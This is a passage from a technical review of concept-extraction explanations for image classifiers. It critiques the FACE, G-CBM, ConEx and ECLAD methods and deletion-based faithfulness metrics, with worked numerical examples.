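Kůr and colleagues compared these limits with measured errors on a ResNet-50. For each of three runs, they drew 25,000 ImageNet validation images, fitted the dictionaries on half and measured the errors on the other half. The dictionaries had 5, 25 or 50 concepts and came from PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. They cut the network just before the final layer or after the last residual stage, where the activations still form a 7-by-7 grid. In both cases the head is linear apart from its bias, so they could calculate $L$ exactly.

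| | Before the final layer | After the last residual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error as a share of $L \cdot \text{RE}$ | 0.25–0.27 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Share due to the direction of the error | 0.25–0.27 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Share that survives averaging over the grid | 1 | 0.37–0.40 |

The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit at the first cut and about a tenth at the second. The lower rows give the factors behind these ratios. $L$ measures the head's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, but the reconstruction errors are spread over many directions, and the head is much less sensitive in most of them. This reduces the error to about 0.26 of the limit at both cuts. At the second cut, some of the errors also cancel because the head averages over the 49 positions. This multiplies the ratio by about 0.38, giving about 0.10.

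The ratios hardly depend on the method or the number of concepts, which is more useful in practice than the limit itself. Within each cut, a dictionary with half the reconstruction error would have roughly half the fidelity error, so reconstruction error was a good guide for comparing these dictionaries. The result covers one network, two late layers and an average over all 1,000 logits. A dictionary designed to preserve the prediction could behave differently.

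The fidelity error for the logit of the predicted class was about 6. Lowering one class's logit by 6 while the others stay the same cuts the odds of that class by a factor of about 400. One likely reason for the large error is that at most 50 concepts had to serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes. ICE, which fits a separate dictionary for each class, lost little accuracy with a similar number of concepts. For the four methods with linear decoders, the contributions added up almost perfectly to the rebuilt logit, with an additivity error below 0.00002, but the rebuilt logit typically differed from the original by about 6.

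Training a better head on the same coefficients reduced the fidelity error by at most 9%, which suggests that most of the error came from information missing from the coefficients rather than from the original head. Kůr and colleagues point out that this can't prove how low the model completeness error is, because a head they didn't try might do better.

For the nonlinear decoder, the upper limit on the attribution error was too large to be of practical use. It ranged from about 1,700 to 2,700, while the actual errors in the logit were roughly between 4 and 8.

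The theorem also does not fully cover this test, because the decoder uses ReLU. Its output consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient jumps at each edge. No finite $M$ can bound such a jump. Kůr and colleagues estimate $M$ from pairs of nearby coefficient lists and note that this underestimates the true value. For this decoder the true value is infinite, so their estimate depends on how close together the sampled pairs are. The same problem would arise with a linear decoder at an earlier layer of a ResNet-50, because the rest of the network contains ReLUs.

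With 50 concepts, the measured additivity error reached 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion, but for gradient times input it never exceeded 0.25. As the number of concepts grew, the fidelity error fell, but the attribution error for insertion stayed almost the same because its additivity error rose. For occlusion, the attribution error dropped below the fidelity error because the fidelity and additivity errors partly cancelled.

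## Can concepts be learned with the model's decision in view?

Kůr and colleagues tested only dictionaries from algorithms that don't use the head, and these dictionaries typically missed the predicted class's logit by about 6. One remedy is to include preserving the prediction in the extraction objective. Yeh and colleagues did this with the correct class labels as the target. In FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), Bhusal and colleagues used the model's own output probabilities instead. They kept most of CRAFT's procedure, including the image crops, the non-negative factors and the Sobol indices, so comparing FACE with CRAFT should show the effect of including the prediction in the objective.

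### The objective

FACE adds one term to the usual NMF problem:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A - UV^\top\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ holds the class probabilities that the head gives for the original activations, and $q$ holds those for the rebuilt ones. Both come from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$:

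$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows quickly when $q$ gives little probability to a class that is likely under $p$. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low reconstruction error and a close match.

The St Bernard example shows this trade-off. Its 6 units of grass added 0.6 to the score and its 2 units of fur added 6, for a total of 6.6. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one of these concepts, and a rival class has a fixed score of 3. Keeping grass leaves a squared error of 4, but the St Bernard score falls to 0.6 and the KL divergence is 2.3. Keeping fur leaves a squared error of 36, but the score falls only to 6 and the divergence is 0.006. With the squared errors halved, the totals are $2 + 2.3\lambda$ for grass and $18 + 0.006\lambda$ for fur. FACE would therefore keep fur only if $\lambda$ were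 above about 7. With a smaller $\lambda$, it would keep grass, as ordinary NMF does.

Because $p$ comes from the network, the target for the misclassified astronaut would be "shovel". But Bhusal and colleagues fitted and tested FACE only on images that the network classified correctly.

### How the optimizer finds the concepts

The standard NMF update rules don't work with the extra term, so FACE uses projected gradient descent. Each step moves $U$ and $V$ a little in the direction that lowers the total, then replaces any negative entries with zero. At the last layer, the gradient with respect to one rebuilt activation $a'$ has a simple form:

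$$(a' - a) + \lambda \sum_c (q_c - p_c)\,w_c$$

The difference $a' - a$ pulls the rebuilt activation towards the original in every direction. The sum acts only along the class weights $w_c$ and lowers the score of any class that the rebuilt activation makes too probable.

Bhusal and colleagues offer a proof that the loss falls at every step if the steps are small enough, and that the procedure settles at a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss. That point may not be the best solution overall. The proof assumes a fixed step size, but their experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps during training, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

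The starting values come from NNDSVD, which finds the main directions of $A$, much as PCA does but without subtracting the average, and builds non-negative vectors from them. For one class with 1,500 images, the whole procedure took about half a minute on an older graphics card.

### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a low reconstruction error offers "no control over predictions". They consider a linear head whose logits are multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax. A large enough $\alpha$ turns any error in the activation, however small, into a large change in the probabilities.

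This is true if one may choose $\alpha$ after seeing the error. But training has already fixed $\alpha$ and the weights by the time anyone extracts concepts, as their own set-up states. For a fixed head, the limit from the previous section applies, and the logits can move by at most $L$ times the reconstruction error. One can even use it to limit the quantity that FACE penalises. If $\Delta$ is the change in the list of logits, then

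$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le \tfrac14\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le \tfrac14 L^2\lVert a - a'\rVert^2$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the KL divergence is the gap between the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials and the tangent to that function, whose curvature never exceeds ½. With $L = 3$, a reconstruction error of 0.1 gives a divergence below 0.023, and the divergence goes to zero as the error does.

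The argument is stronger as a claim that reconstruction error controls the probabilities only loosely. With $L = 3$ and an error of 2, the limit is 9, which is useless when the actual divergences are below 1. The logit errors of about 6 that Kůr and colleagues found would also put the limit at 9 or more. At realistic dictionary sizes, reconstruction error therefore guarantees very little about the probabilities, although it may still predict them well in practice.

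### What the KL penalty guarantees

In place of that limit, Bhusal and colleagues rely on Pinsker's inequality:

$$\lVert p - q\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities and lies between 0 and 2. If the predicted class's probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than this sum, rebuilding the activation cannot change the predicted class. FACE's average divergence for ResNet-34 on ImageNet is 0.220, so the sum is at most 0.66 on average.

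Pinsker's inequality converts a measured divergence into a limit on the change in probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that the divergence will be small. It holds for any two sets of probabilities, whatever method produced the dictionary. CRAFT's average divergence of 0.240 gives a limit of 0.69, nearly the same as FACE's. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that the limit depends on the value reached at the end of optimization.

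They also claim that the penalty makes the softmax behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activation. This doesn't follow, because even when the divergence is zero and $q$ equals $p$, the softmax is as curved there as at the original activation. For instance, if a two-class model gives a probability of 0.5, a linear estimate of the effect of lowering the logit by 4 is a reduction of 1 in the probability, but the actual reduction is 0.48.

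Matching probabilities is also a weaker constraint than matching logits. Suppose a model with two classes has a logit difference of 10, and the rebuilt activation gives 6. The probability of the predicted class only falls from 0.99995 to 0.998, and the KL divergence is about 0.002, but concept contributions that add up to 6 would miss two fifths of the logit difference. A dictionary can therefore have a low penalty under FACE and still have a large attribution error.

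### Results on three datasets

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five COCO classes (everyday scenes) and 4,000 from CelebA (celebrity portraits). For CelebA they trained classifiers to distinguish black hair, blond hair, gray hair and hats. Every method used 25 concepts, and the figures are averages over five runs.

The reconstruction error here is the average squared difference per number. The deletion score is a version of C-Deletion that measures the fall in accuracy, so a higher score is better here.

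| ICE / CRAFT / FACE | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.296 / 0.451 / 0.497 | 0.359 / 0.240 / 0.220 | 0.484 / 0.752 / 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 / 0.191 / 0.180 | 0.469 / 0.400 / 0.221 | 0.346 / 0.646 / 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.308 / 0.457 / 0.462 | 0.596 / 0.600 / 0.458 | 0.632 / 0.691 / 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.111 / 0.192 / 0.166 | 0.631 / 0.793 / 0.296 | 0.485 / 0.571 / 0.905 |
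| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.148 / 0.498 / 0.375 | 0.212 / 0.110 / 0.021 | 0.365 / 0.604 / 0.635 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.135 / 0.247 / 0.156 | 0.121 / 0.160 / 0.022 | 0.385 / 0.592 / 0.649 |

FACE has the lowest KL divergence and the highest deletion score in every row. On ImageNet, its divergence is 8% below CRAFT's for ResNet-34 but 45% below for MobileNetV2. The network's top class also stayed the same for every image when the head received FACE's rebuilt activations. With CRAFT's rebuilt activations, ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of the trains.

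In the ImageNet row for ResNet-34, ICE has by far the smallest reconstruction error but the largest divergence, which supports the complaint that reconstruction error only loosely controls divergence. Choosing between these dictionaries by reconstruction error would select the least faithful one. Kůr and colleagues found a close link between reconstruction and fidelity, but they compared dictionaries fitted to the same activations. The link may not hold here because ICE normally factorizes grid positions, while CRAFT factorizes averaged crops.

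FACE leads in deletion partly because it preserves the class better. The deletion score measures how far accuracy falls from its level before any concepts are removed. If only 40% of CRAFT's rebuilt activations for "train" lead to the right class, accuracy can fall by at most 40 percentage points, however well CRAFT ranks its concepts.

### Does the penalty cause the improvement?

FACE differs from CRAFT in its optimizer as well as its penalty, and its starting values matter a great deal. A run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged would separate these effects, but the reported sweeps don't include one.

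The appendix reports a sweep of $\lambda$ on ImageNet that starts at $10^{-25}$, a penalty too small to affect the calculation. The average KL divergence is 0.302 for every value from there up to $10^{-5}$.

| $\lambda$ | $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | $10^5$ | $10^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.466 | 1.744 | 1.866 |

Bhusal and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each dataset, and they used $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO when testing different numbers of concepts. If the main results use the same value, the weighted penalty is about 0.000002, while the reconstruction term is about 0.25 even when averaged over all the entries of $A$. The optimizer stops once the total changes by less than 0.001, so on those two datasets FACE would be ordinary NMF with a different optimizer and starting point.

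The right-hand side of the table is odder still. Giving the divergence more weight makes it larger. That can't happen if the optimizer finds the best solution for each $\lambda$. Let the best solutions for $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$ have reconstruction terms $R_1, R_2$ and divergences $K_1, K_2$. Each must be at least as good as the other at its own setting:

$$R_1 + \lambda_1 K_1 \le R_2 + \lambda_1 K_2, \qquad R_2 + \lambda_2 K_2 \le R_1 + \lambda_2 K_1$$

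Adding the two lines and cancelling gives $K_2 \le K_1$. So either the optimizer stops far from the best solution when $\lambda$ is large, or the divergence in the table was measured on different activations from those used for fitting. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that 1,000 class probabilities are hard to match, which is consistent with the optimizer failing. They report that deletion and insertion scores fall sharply on ImageNet and COCO once $\lambda$ passes about 1,000, and that accuracy on ImageNet also falls. Results for "cassette", "chainsaw" and "church" got worse, while those for "parachute" and "French horn" hardly changed.

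The evidence on whether the penalty has an effect is mixed. Bhusal and colleagues report that a penalty of $10^{-5}$ clearly improves deletion and insertion, which is difficult to reconcile with the unchanged divergence. When they replaced the KL term with the squared difference between logits, the deletion score on ImageNet dropped from 0.891 to 0.824. Replacing an inactive penalty should make no difference, so this suggests the penalty had an effect. FACE's divergence is 0.220 in that test and in the main results. The sweep uses the same network and the same number of images and concepts, but its lowest divergence is 0.302, which would be worse than CRAFT's.

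The starting values have a much clearer effect. When Bhusal and colleagues ran FACE on the class "golf", starting from NNDSVD instead of random values lowered the KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. That 0.53 gap in deletion score is almost four times the average gap between FACE and CRAFT on the same network.

The reconstruction errors also suggest that the methods differ in more than the penalty. CRAFT minimises reconstruction error alone, so on the same activations its best solution can't have a larger error than FACE's. Yet CRAFT's reported error is larger in four of the six rows of the results table, so its factorization either did not reach its best solution or came from different data.

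CelebA gives the best evidence for the penalty itself, because $\lambda$ was set to $10^5$ there and scores kept improving up to about that value. FACE's divergence on CelebA is a fifth of CRAFT's with ResNet-34 and a seventh with MobileNetV2. The deletion score rises by only 0.03 and 0.06, about as much as CRAFT's scores vary between runs. Deletion improves much more on ImageNet and COCO, where the penalty was probably negligible. These results suggest that a strong penalty preserves the predictions of a classifier with few classes, and that better optimization explains much of the remaining improvement.

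### Most of the importance in one concept

Bhusal and colleagues also consider it an advantage that FACE concentrates importance in a few concepts. They measure this with the Gini index, which is 0 when all concepts are equally important. With 25 concepts, its maximum is 0.96, reached when one concept has all the importance.

FACE scores 0.947 and 0.949 on COCO for the two networks, and 0.947 on ImageNet for MobileNetV2. These values are close to the index's maximum, which is reached when one concept has all the importance. Moving importance from the top concept to the next one lowers the index by 0.08 times the amount moved, and moving it further down the list lowers it more. At an index of 0.947, the other 24 concepts together therefore have at most 16% of the importance.

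The insertion and deletion scores show the same pattern for "golf". FACE scores 0.98 on insertion and 0.92 on deletion. The scores would be 0.98 and 0.96 if one concept alone were enough to recover the class and removing it always destroyed the prediction.

The starting values may explain this. When all activations are non-negative and the average isn't subtracted, their main direction is close to the average activation. NNDSVD starts the first concept there, and the optimizer may leave it mostly unchanged. The top concept for "golf" would then be roughly the typical golf activation. Such a concept does well on all three measures, but it explains a "golf" classification by the image's resemblance to golf pictures. Low complexity is useful only if the one remaining concept is more specific than the class.

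### A new predictor built on concepts

Other recent methods connect concepts to predictions by changing the steps after extraction. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) describes G-CBM, a graph-based classifier that both predicts from concepts and scores their importance.

The researchers first cut the training images into overlapping patches, run these through a frozen network and apply NMF to the activations. Class labels affect this step only by guiding the choice of how many concepts to extract. The researchers try 6 to 16, and prefer a number for which each concept's strongest patches come mostly from one class and the concepts cover the classes evenly. The concept vectors stay fixed after this step.

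For a new image with $n$ patches, NMF coefficients $s_{jv}$ measure how much of concept $v$ patch $j$ contains, and the method discards coefficients below a threshold. Each concept then becomes a node in a graph, with the value

$$h_v = \mathrm{GELU}\Big(\frac1n \sum_{j} s_{jv}\, a_j\Big)$$

where $a_j$ is the patch's activation and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. A graph attention network lets every node draw on the values of all the others, averages the results and returns class probabilities. Training on the correct labels adjusts only this network and its final layer. The importance of concept $v$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives of the predicted class's probability with respect to the numbers in $h_v$.

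This explains a substitute for the original classifier, and the two differ in accuracy, measured as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With a ResNet-50, AUC rose on all four datasets, including from 0.891 to 0.923 on one collection of skin lesions. With MobileNetV2, it fell on all four, including from 0.901 to 0.830 on another skin collection. Some of the gains were also measured on few images. The largest, from 0.903 to 0.960, was on a collection of 200 images, with 15%, or 30, used for testing.

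To test how well the graph explains its own decisions, nodes were removed in order of importance. This lowered the area under the prediction curve by 10 to 16 points more than removing them at random. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but that is a low standard for a gradient taken from the same model. Because the score ignores signs, a concept that counts as evidence against the class can rank near the top. A concept with no matching patch can also score high, because the derivative need not be zero when the node's value is zero.

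Each node holds the full activations of the matching patches, weighted by the coefficients, rather than just the amount of the concept. If a "wheel" patch also shows a red stripe, the predictor receives information about the stripe through the wheel node, even if no concept in the dictionary represents it. The importance assigned to "wheel" may therefore come partly from whatever tends to appear next to wheels.

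### Concepts chosen from words

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original classifier and takes the concepts from outside it. The language model GPT-4o generates visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model searches the images for them. The method keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and meets a threshold for how much of the object it covers. This gave 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

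The concept vector is the average activation of 100 segments that show the attribute minus the average for 100 segments that show others. Elisha and colleagues use it to locate the concept on the network's feature map, and multiply the resulting map by a heatmap of the class score. To weigh concept $k$, they blank out the region where they found it and run the classifier again:

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without } k)}{p_c(x)}$$

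If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight is 0.75. ConEx computes this weight from the original network's output, without reconstructed activations or a new predictor. In this respect it is closer to the original decision than G-CBM or FACE, whose importance scores describe the output on reconstructed activations.

But blanking out a region removes everything in it. A "yellow beak" and a "long beak" occupy the same pixels, so the test, like a heatmap, can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the shape.

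The choice of candidate concepts is a more serious restriction. A list of attributes that describe a hornbill is unlikely to include the branch behind it, and the coverage rule favours concepts that lie on the object. If the classifier relies on the branch, a faithful explanation has to show it, although Elisha and colleagues present the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength. ACE could find the basketball jerseys because it took its concepts from the activations, whereas ConEx could report them only if GPT-4o had listed them.

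The tests suggest that the vectors themselves contribute little to the scores. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Elisha and colleagues replaced the vectors with ones built as in ACE, ICE and MCD, and the insertion score for pixels fell from 59.2 to between 57.5 and 58.2. Adding the concept procedure to an existing heatmap method had a larger effect in two of three cases. For example, it raised the score of the widely used Grad-CAM from 54.9 to 58.7.

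Neither ConEx nor G-CBM uses the classifier's predictions to learn its concept vectors. G-CBM fixes the vectors before it trains the predictor, and ConEx computes them from segments without using the classifier's head. Among the methods that find concepts for an existing classifier, FACE and the method of Yeh and colleagues remain the clearest attempts to learn concepts from its predictions.

### What predictive supervision can lose

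A dictionary fitted to predictions may drop concepts that the network represents but doesn't use for the class in question. For example, a network might represent a person's age without using it to recognise hats. Dropping such concepts is an advantage if the aim is to explain one decision, as with grass and the St Bernard, but a drawback for someone who wants to know what else the network has learned, perhaps because they plan to train a new head on the same activations. FACE's reconstruction term partly protects these concepts, and a larger $\lambda$ weakens that protection.

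Predictions also constrain the concepts only weakly when there are few classes. The four probabilities for a CelebA portrait depend only on the differences between four logits, so three numbers determine them, while a ResNet-34 activation has 512 dimensions. At the last layer, the KL term therefore constrains only three directions, and the reconstruction term alone constrains the other 509. This helps explain why FACE matched the model's probabilities on CelebA so well, so a good match there is weak evidence for the particular concepts it learned.

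Bhusal and colleagues hope that supervision will also help to choose between the many possible dictionaries, which unsupervised methods can't do. The penalty depends on $U$ and $V$ only through their product, so it can favour one rebuilt activation over another but can't separate two dictionaries that rebuild the same activation exactly, like those in the worked example for NMF. Both dictionaries give the head the same input, so the KL divergence is zero for both. Choosing between them requires a condition on the individual vectors, such as the coherence term of Yeh and colleagues.

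Bhusal and colleagues did no user study, and they acknowledge that whether people can recognise the resulting concepts is an open question. In a study of ConEx, which starts from words, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right group of examples 72% of the time, against 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD. ConEx's higher score is expected because its concepts were selected for having a name, and it doesn't show that the classifier relies on them.

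For gray hair, CRAFT's top concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead, and FACE's shows facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the face, and warn against preferring the hair explanation because it looks more plausible. The warning is sound, and the conclusion may be right, since people with gray hair tend to have older faces. But the three methods use different dictionaries, and nobody knows which features this classifier uses. Editing the portraits so that only the hair or only the face changes would test the claim without relying on their dictionaries.

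## How are the explanations tested against the model's decisions?

The disagreement between CRAFT, ICE and FACE about gray hair is hard to settle because researchers usually can't look up what a network relies on. Instead, they remove concepts and check whether the importance scores predicted the change in output. Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of this kind from work on heatmaps. All three change the coefficients $u$ of one image and compute the rebuilt output $y(u) = g(uV^\top)$.

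### Removing and restoring concepts

*C-Deletion* sets the concepts' coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and plots the output after each removal. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

*C-Insertion* starts with all concepts set to zero and restores them one at a time, and a larger area under the output curve is better. Fel and colleagues write in their main text that concepts are added in increasing order of importance, which must be a slip. With the contributions 4, 2 and −3 from the earlier example, adding the highest first gives the outputs 0, 4, 6, 3, while adding the lowest first gives 0, −3, −1, 3. A large area indicates a good ranking only when the highest is added first, as it is in their appendix.

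Both tests use only the order of the scores. *C-μFidelity* also uses their sizes, by correlating the total importance of random groups $S$ of $m$ concepts with the fall in output when each group is missing:

$$\mu F = \rho_{|S| = m}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i(u),\ \ y(u) - y(u \text{ with } u_i = 0 \text{ for } i \in S)\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over the groups, and 1 is a perfect result. The formula does not fix the group size $m$. With $m = 1$, the fall in output is by definition the occlusion score, so occlusion would get a perfect result at any layer of any network. Only larger groups test whether the scores still predict the fall in output when several concepts are removed together.

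### Scores from different papers don't compare

Bhusal and colleagues also report a "concept deletion" score for FACE, but they measure the area over the accuracy curve, so higher is better. A curve that starts at 1 and has an area of 0.1 under it would score 0.9 by this measure and 0.1 by the area under the curve.

Subtracting from 1 doesn't make the two scores comparable, because one curve plots the model's output and the other plots its accuracy. If removing the top concept cuts the probability of "golf" from 0.99 to 0.6, the output drops by more than a third, but accuracy on that image doesn't change because "golf" is still the most probable class.

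The area under the curve also depends on the number of concepts, $k$. If the prediction depends on only one concept, and that concept is removed first, the output falls from 1 to 0 at the first removal. With the points joined by straight lines, the area is then $1/(2k)$, which is 0.05 for 10 concepts and 0.02 for 25, even though the rankings are equally good.

A poor dictionary can even improve a C-Deletion score. If the rebuilt activation barely supports the class, the output curve starts low and the area under it is small, which Fel and colleagues define as a good result. The scores are safest for comparing importance methods on the same dictionary within one study.

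### Results across the layers of a ResNet50

Fel and colleagues tested eight importance methods at four blocks of a ResNet50. The average C-Deletion score fell towards the end of the network, while C-Insertion and C-μFidelity rose. Because all three changes are improvements, the researchers conclude that the importance estimates become more faithful near the output.

Part of this trend doesn't depend on what the network has learned. After the last block, the network only averages over positions and takes a weighted sum, so the optimality theorems apply and several of the eight methods get the best possible score, which raises the average at that block. The dictionary also differs between blocks, which changes the starting height of every curve.

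The plot does support the narrower claim that the importance scores at earlier blocks are worse at predicting the effect of removing concepts, so anyone who uses concepts from those layers has more reason to check them.

### Why a perfect score can be empty

At the last layer, removing a group of concepts lowers the rebuilt logit by the sum of their contributions $c_i$, which are also their occlusion scores. C-μFidelity therefore correlates the list of group totals with itself and equals 1, unless every group has the same total, which leaves the correlation undefined. This holds whatever the image, training or concepts, even for random concept vectors and random class weights.

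The test leaves out any part of the logit that the dictionary doesn't rebuild. For example, the earlier activation $(3, 1, 2)$ had a logit of 9, but if the dictionary holds only the first two coordinate directions, the rebuilt logit is 5. Removing the first concept lowers the rebuilt logit by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 2, exactly as occlusion predicts, but neither the explanation nor the test covers the other 4 points of the original logit.

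Because the removal tests run on the rebuilt predictor, they mean little if its fidelity error, as Kůr and colleagues define it, is large.

The test also doesn't evaluate the names people give the concepts. If someone labels the first concept "grass" and the second "fur" when the labels should be swapped, every number stays the same.

One could subtract a concept from the original activation instead of the rebuilt one, using $g(a - u_i v_i)$, to include what the dictionary missed. At the last layer, the logit would still fall by $c_i$. At an earlier layer, this would measure the concept's effect with the missed part present. However, the subtraction can produce negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

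### Unfamiliar activations and the choice of baseline

Every deletion curve ends with an activation of all zeros, which no ordinary photograph produces, and the activations shortly before that point are nearly as unusual. A linear head processes these inputs like any others. When concepts are removed at an earlier layer, however, the rest of the network receives activations unlike those it was trained on, such as those for a St Bernard with no fur, head or background. Its output may then reflect how unusual the input is more than the importance of what was removed. Fel and colleagues apply their OOD metric, the distance to the nearest real activations, only to complete reconstructions. Computing it after each removal would show where the activations on a curve stop resembling real ones.

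One way to remove a concept is to set its coefficient to zero, and another is to set it to its average value. The choice can change which concept ranks as more important. Suppose an airplane photograph has a "sky" coefficient of 4 and a "wing" coefficient of 2, both with a weight of 1, while the average photograph has 3 units of sky and no wing. Compared with zero, sky contributes 4 and wing contributes 2. Compared with the average photograph, sky contributes only 1 and wing still contributes 2, so wing now ranks above sky.

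Both comparisons are reasonable, and someone asking why the network said "airplane" rather than something else may well prefer the second. But C-Deletion with a zero baseline would penalise it, because removing the wing first lowers the logit only from 6 to 4, while removing the sky first lowers it to 2. Fel and colleagues use zero in their tests and in their versions of occlusion and integrated gradients, so those methods and the tests already represent a missing concept in the same way. ACE's grey filling is also a baseline, and Fel warns that it can bias the concepts themselves.

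### Concepts that stand in for each other

The earlier "car" head that accepts either wheels or windows can also show how overlapping concepts affect C-Deletion. Suppose it adds a little for a road:

$$y = \min(1,\ u_1 + u_2) + 0.2\,u_3$$

With all three coefficients at 1, the output is 1.2. Occlusion gives the wheels and windows an importance of 0 each, and the road 0.2. Integrated gradients gives the wheels and windows 0.5 each, and the road 0.2.

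| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, wheels, windows (occlusion) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wheels, windows, road (integrated gradients) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The second order gives the smaller area, so C-Deletion correctly ranks the order that puts the road last as better. The test is therefore informative with a nonlinear head. But the first order is better after one removal and the second is better after two, and no order is best at both steps. At the last layer, removing the largest contribution first is always best, but that guarantee doesn't hold here.

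The flat start of the second curve doesn't mean wheels are unimportant. Dictionaries with duplicate concepts, like ACE's three ocean surfaces, are especially likely to produce such curves.

### Planting concepts in the training data

A test can avoid the rebuilt predictor if the researchers know beforehand which concepts matter. Yeh and colleagues did this with generated shapes, only some of which determined the labels. Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022) built a more general version in *ECLAD* that needs no human judges, and applied it to several methods, including their own.

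In one of the six synthetic datasets, every image contains a plus sign and the letter of its class, A or B. The generator records which pixels belong to each element. A good explanation should find the letters and give the plus sign an importance near zero.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues first match every extracted concept to the nearest element. For each pixel in the concept's region, they measure the distance to the nearest pixel of the element, do the same in the other direction, add up the distances, and average over the images. A concept counts as *aligned* if its nearest element is one that defines a class and the distance is below a threshold. *Representation correctness* is minus the average distance of the aligned concepts, so 0 is perfect. *Importance correctness* compares the scores $I$ of the two groups:

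$$\text{IC} = \frac{\text{mean } |I| \text{ of aligned concepts} - \text{mean } |I| \text{ of unaligned concepts}}{\text{largest } |I|}$$

If the aligned concepts score 1 and 0.6 and the unaligned ones 0.1 each, the result is 0.7.

ECLAD enlarges the activation maps of several layers to the size of the image, stacks them into one vector per pixel, and groups these vectors into concepts with k-means. To score a concept for a class, it computes gradient times activation at each of the concept's pixels, averages over images of the class, and subtracts the average over all other images.

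The researchers compared ECLAD with ACE and with Yeh and colleagues' method on the synthetic data and on two sets of industrial photographs with marked defects, using five network architectures and 20 random seeds. They describe one example in detail, a ResNet-34 trained on the letters. ECLAD found separate concepts for A, B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign a low score. ACE found B and the plus sign but not A. It also produced several concepts for random patches of background and scored some of these concepts as important. Yeh and colleagues' method returned two concepts for B and none for A or the plus sign.

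Over all runs, ECLAD located the elements about as well as ACE and better than Yeh and colleagues' method. ACE did better where elements had clear outlines, as expected of a method that starts from segments. ECLAD did best on importance correctness, in all experiments according to the paper's summary, but only for most combinations of dataset and network according to its detailed discussion.

### What if the network ignores a planted concept?

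We can know how the data were made without knowing what the network learned from them. To tell A from B, a network needs to look for only one of the letters. Suppose it checks for B and treats everything else as A. A faithful explanation would give B an importance of 1 and A an importance of 0. Both letters count as aligned, so its importance correctness would be 0.5, while an explanation that wrongly gave A an importance of 1 also would get a perfect score. ACE and Yeh and colleagues' method may therefore not have been wrong to miss the letter A.

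Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the network learned the intended features. They keep the tasks simple, train to convergence and vary the seeds and architectures. Averaging helps only if different networks rely on different letters.

ECLAD's scoring rule also suits the test because the data generator balances irrelevant elements between the classes. If the network responds to the plus sign in the same way everywhere, ECLAD's subtraction cancels that response. This is a sensible way to treat a cue that can't separate the classes, but ACE's TCAV scores include no such subtraction and ignore the size of an effect.

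*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) applies the method to signals instead of images and handles the ambiguity more openly. In one dataset, the first class contains a planted shape and the second contains only a noisy square wave. A network could recognise the second class by its uninterrupted background, so the researchers count that background as a valid concept too. This avoids penalising a correct explanation, but it can also give an explanation credit for identifying a cue that the network ignores.

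A later benchmark on planted patterns suggests that a method good at finding a cue may not be good at estimating its importance. *CENDRe* (2026) compares three versions of its own method with ECLAD-ts and MultiVISION on nine datasets of signals with local patterns. The location score measures overlap with the planted pattern, and the importance score measures how well the concepts follow the network's importance signal over time. Higher is better for both.

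| Average over nine datasets | Location | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe, silhouette | about 0.65 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | about 0.63 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | lowest | 0.722 |

Silhouette and HDBSCAN are ways of choosing the number of clusters from the data. ECLAD-ts ranked first for location on all nine datasets but last on average for importance, where its results also varied most. *CENDRe* attributes this to ECLAD-ts's broad regions, which cover the planted pattern but also a lot else. Choosing its number of clusters by the location score probably helped ECLAD-ts on location.

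ECLAD scored best on importance in the paper that introduced it, while its successor came last on importance in a paper that introduced a rival. These results don't contradict each other, since the data and exact measures differ, but they show how much the outcome depends on who designs the benchmark. The importance signal in the second test is presumably also an estimate, so the importance column is weaker evidence than the location column.

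### Known categories in ordinary photographs

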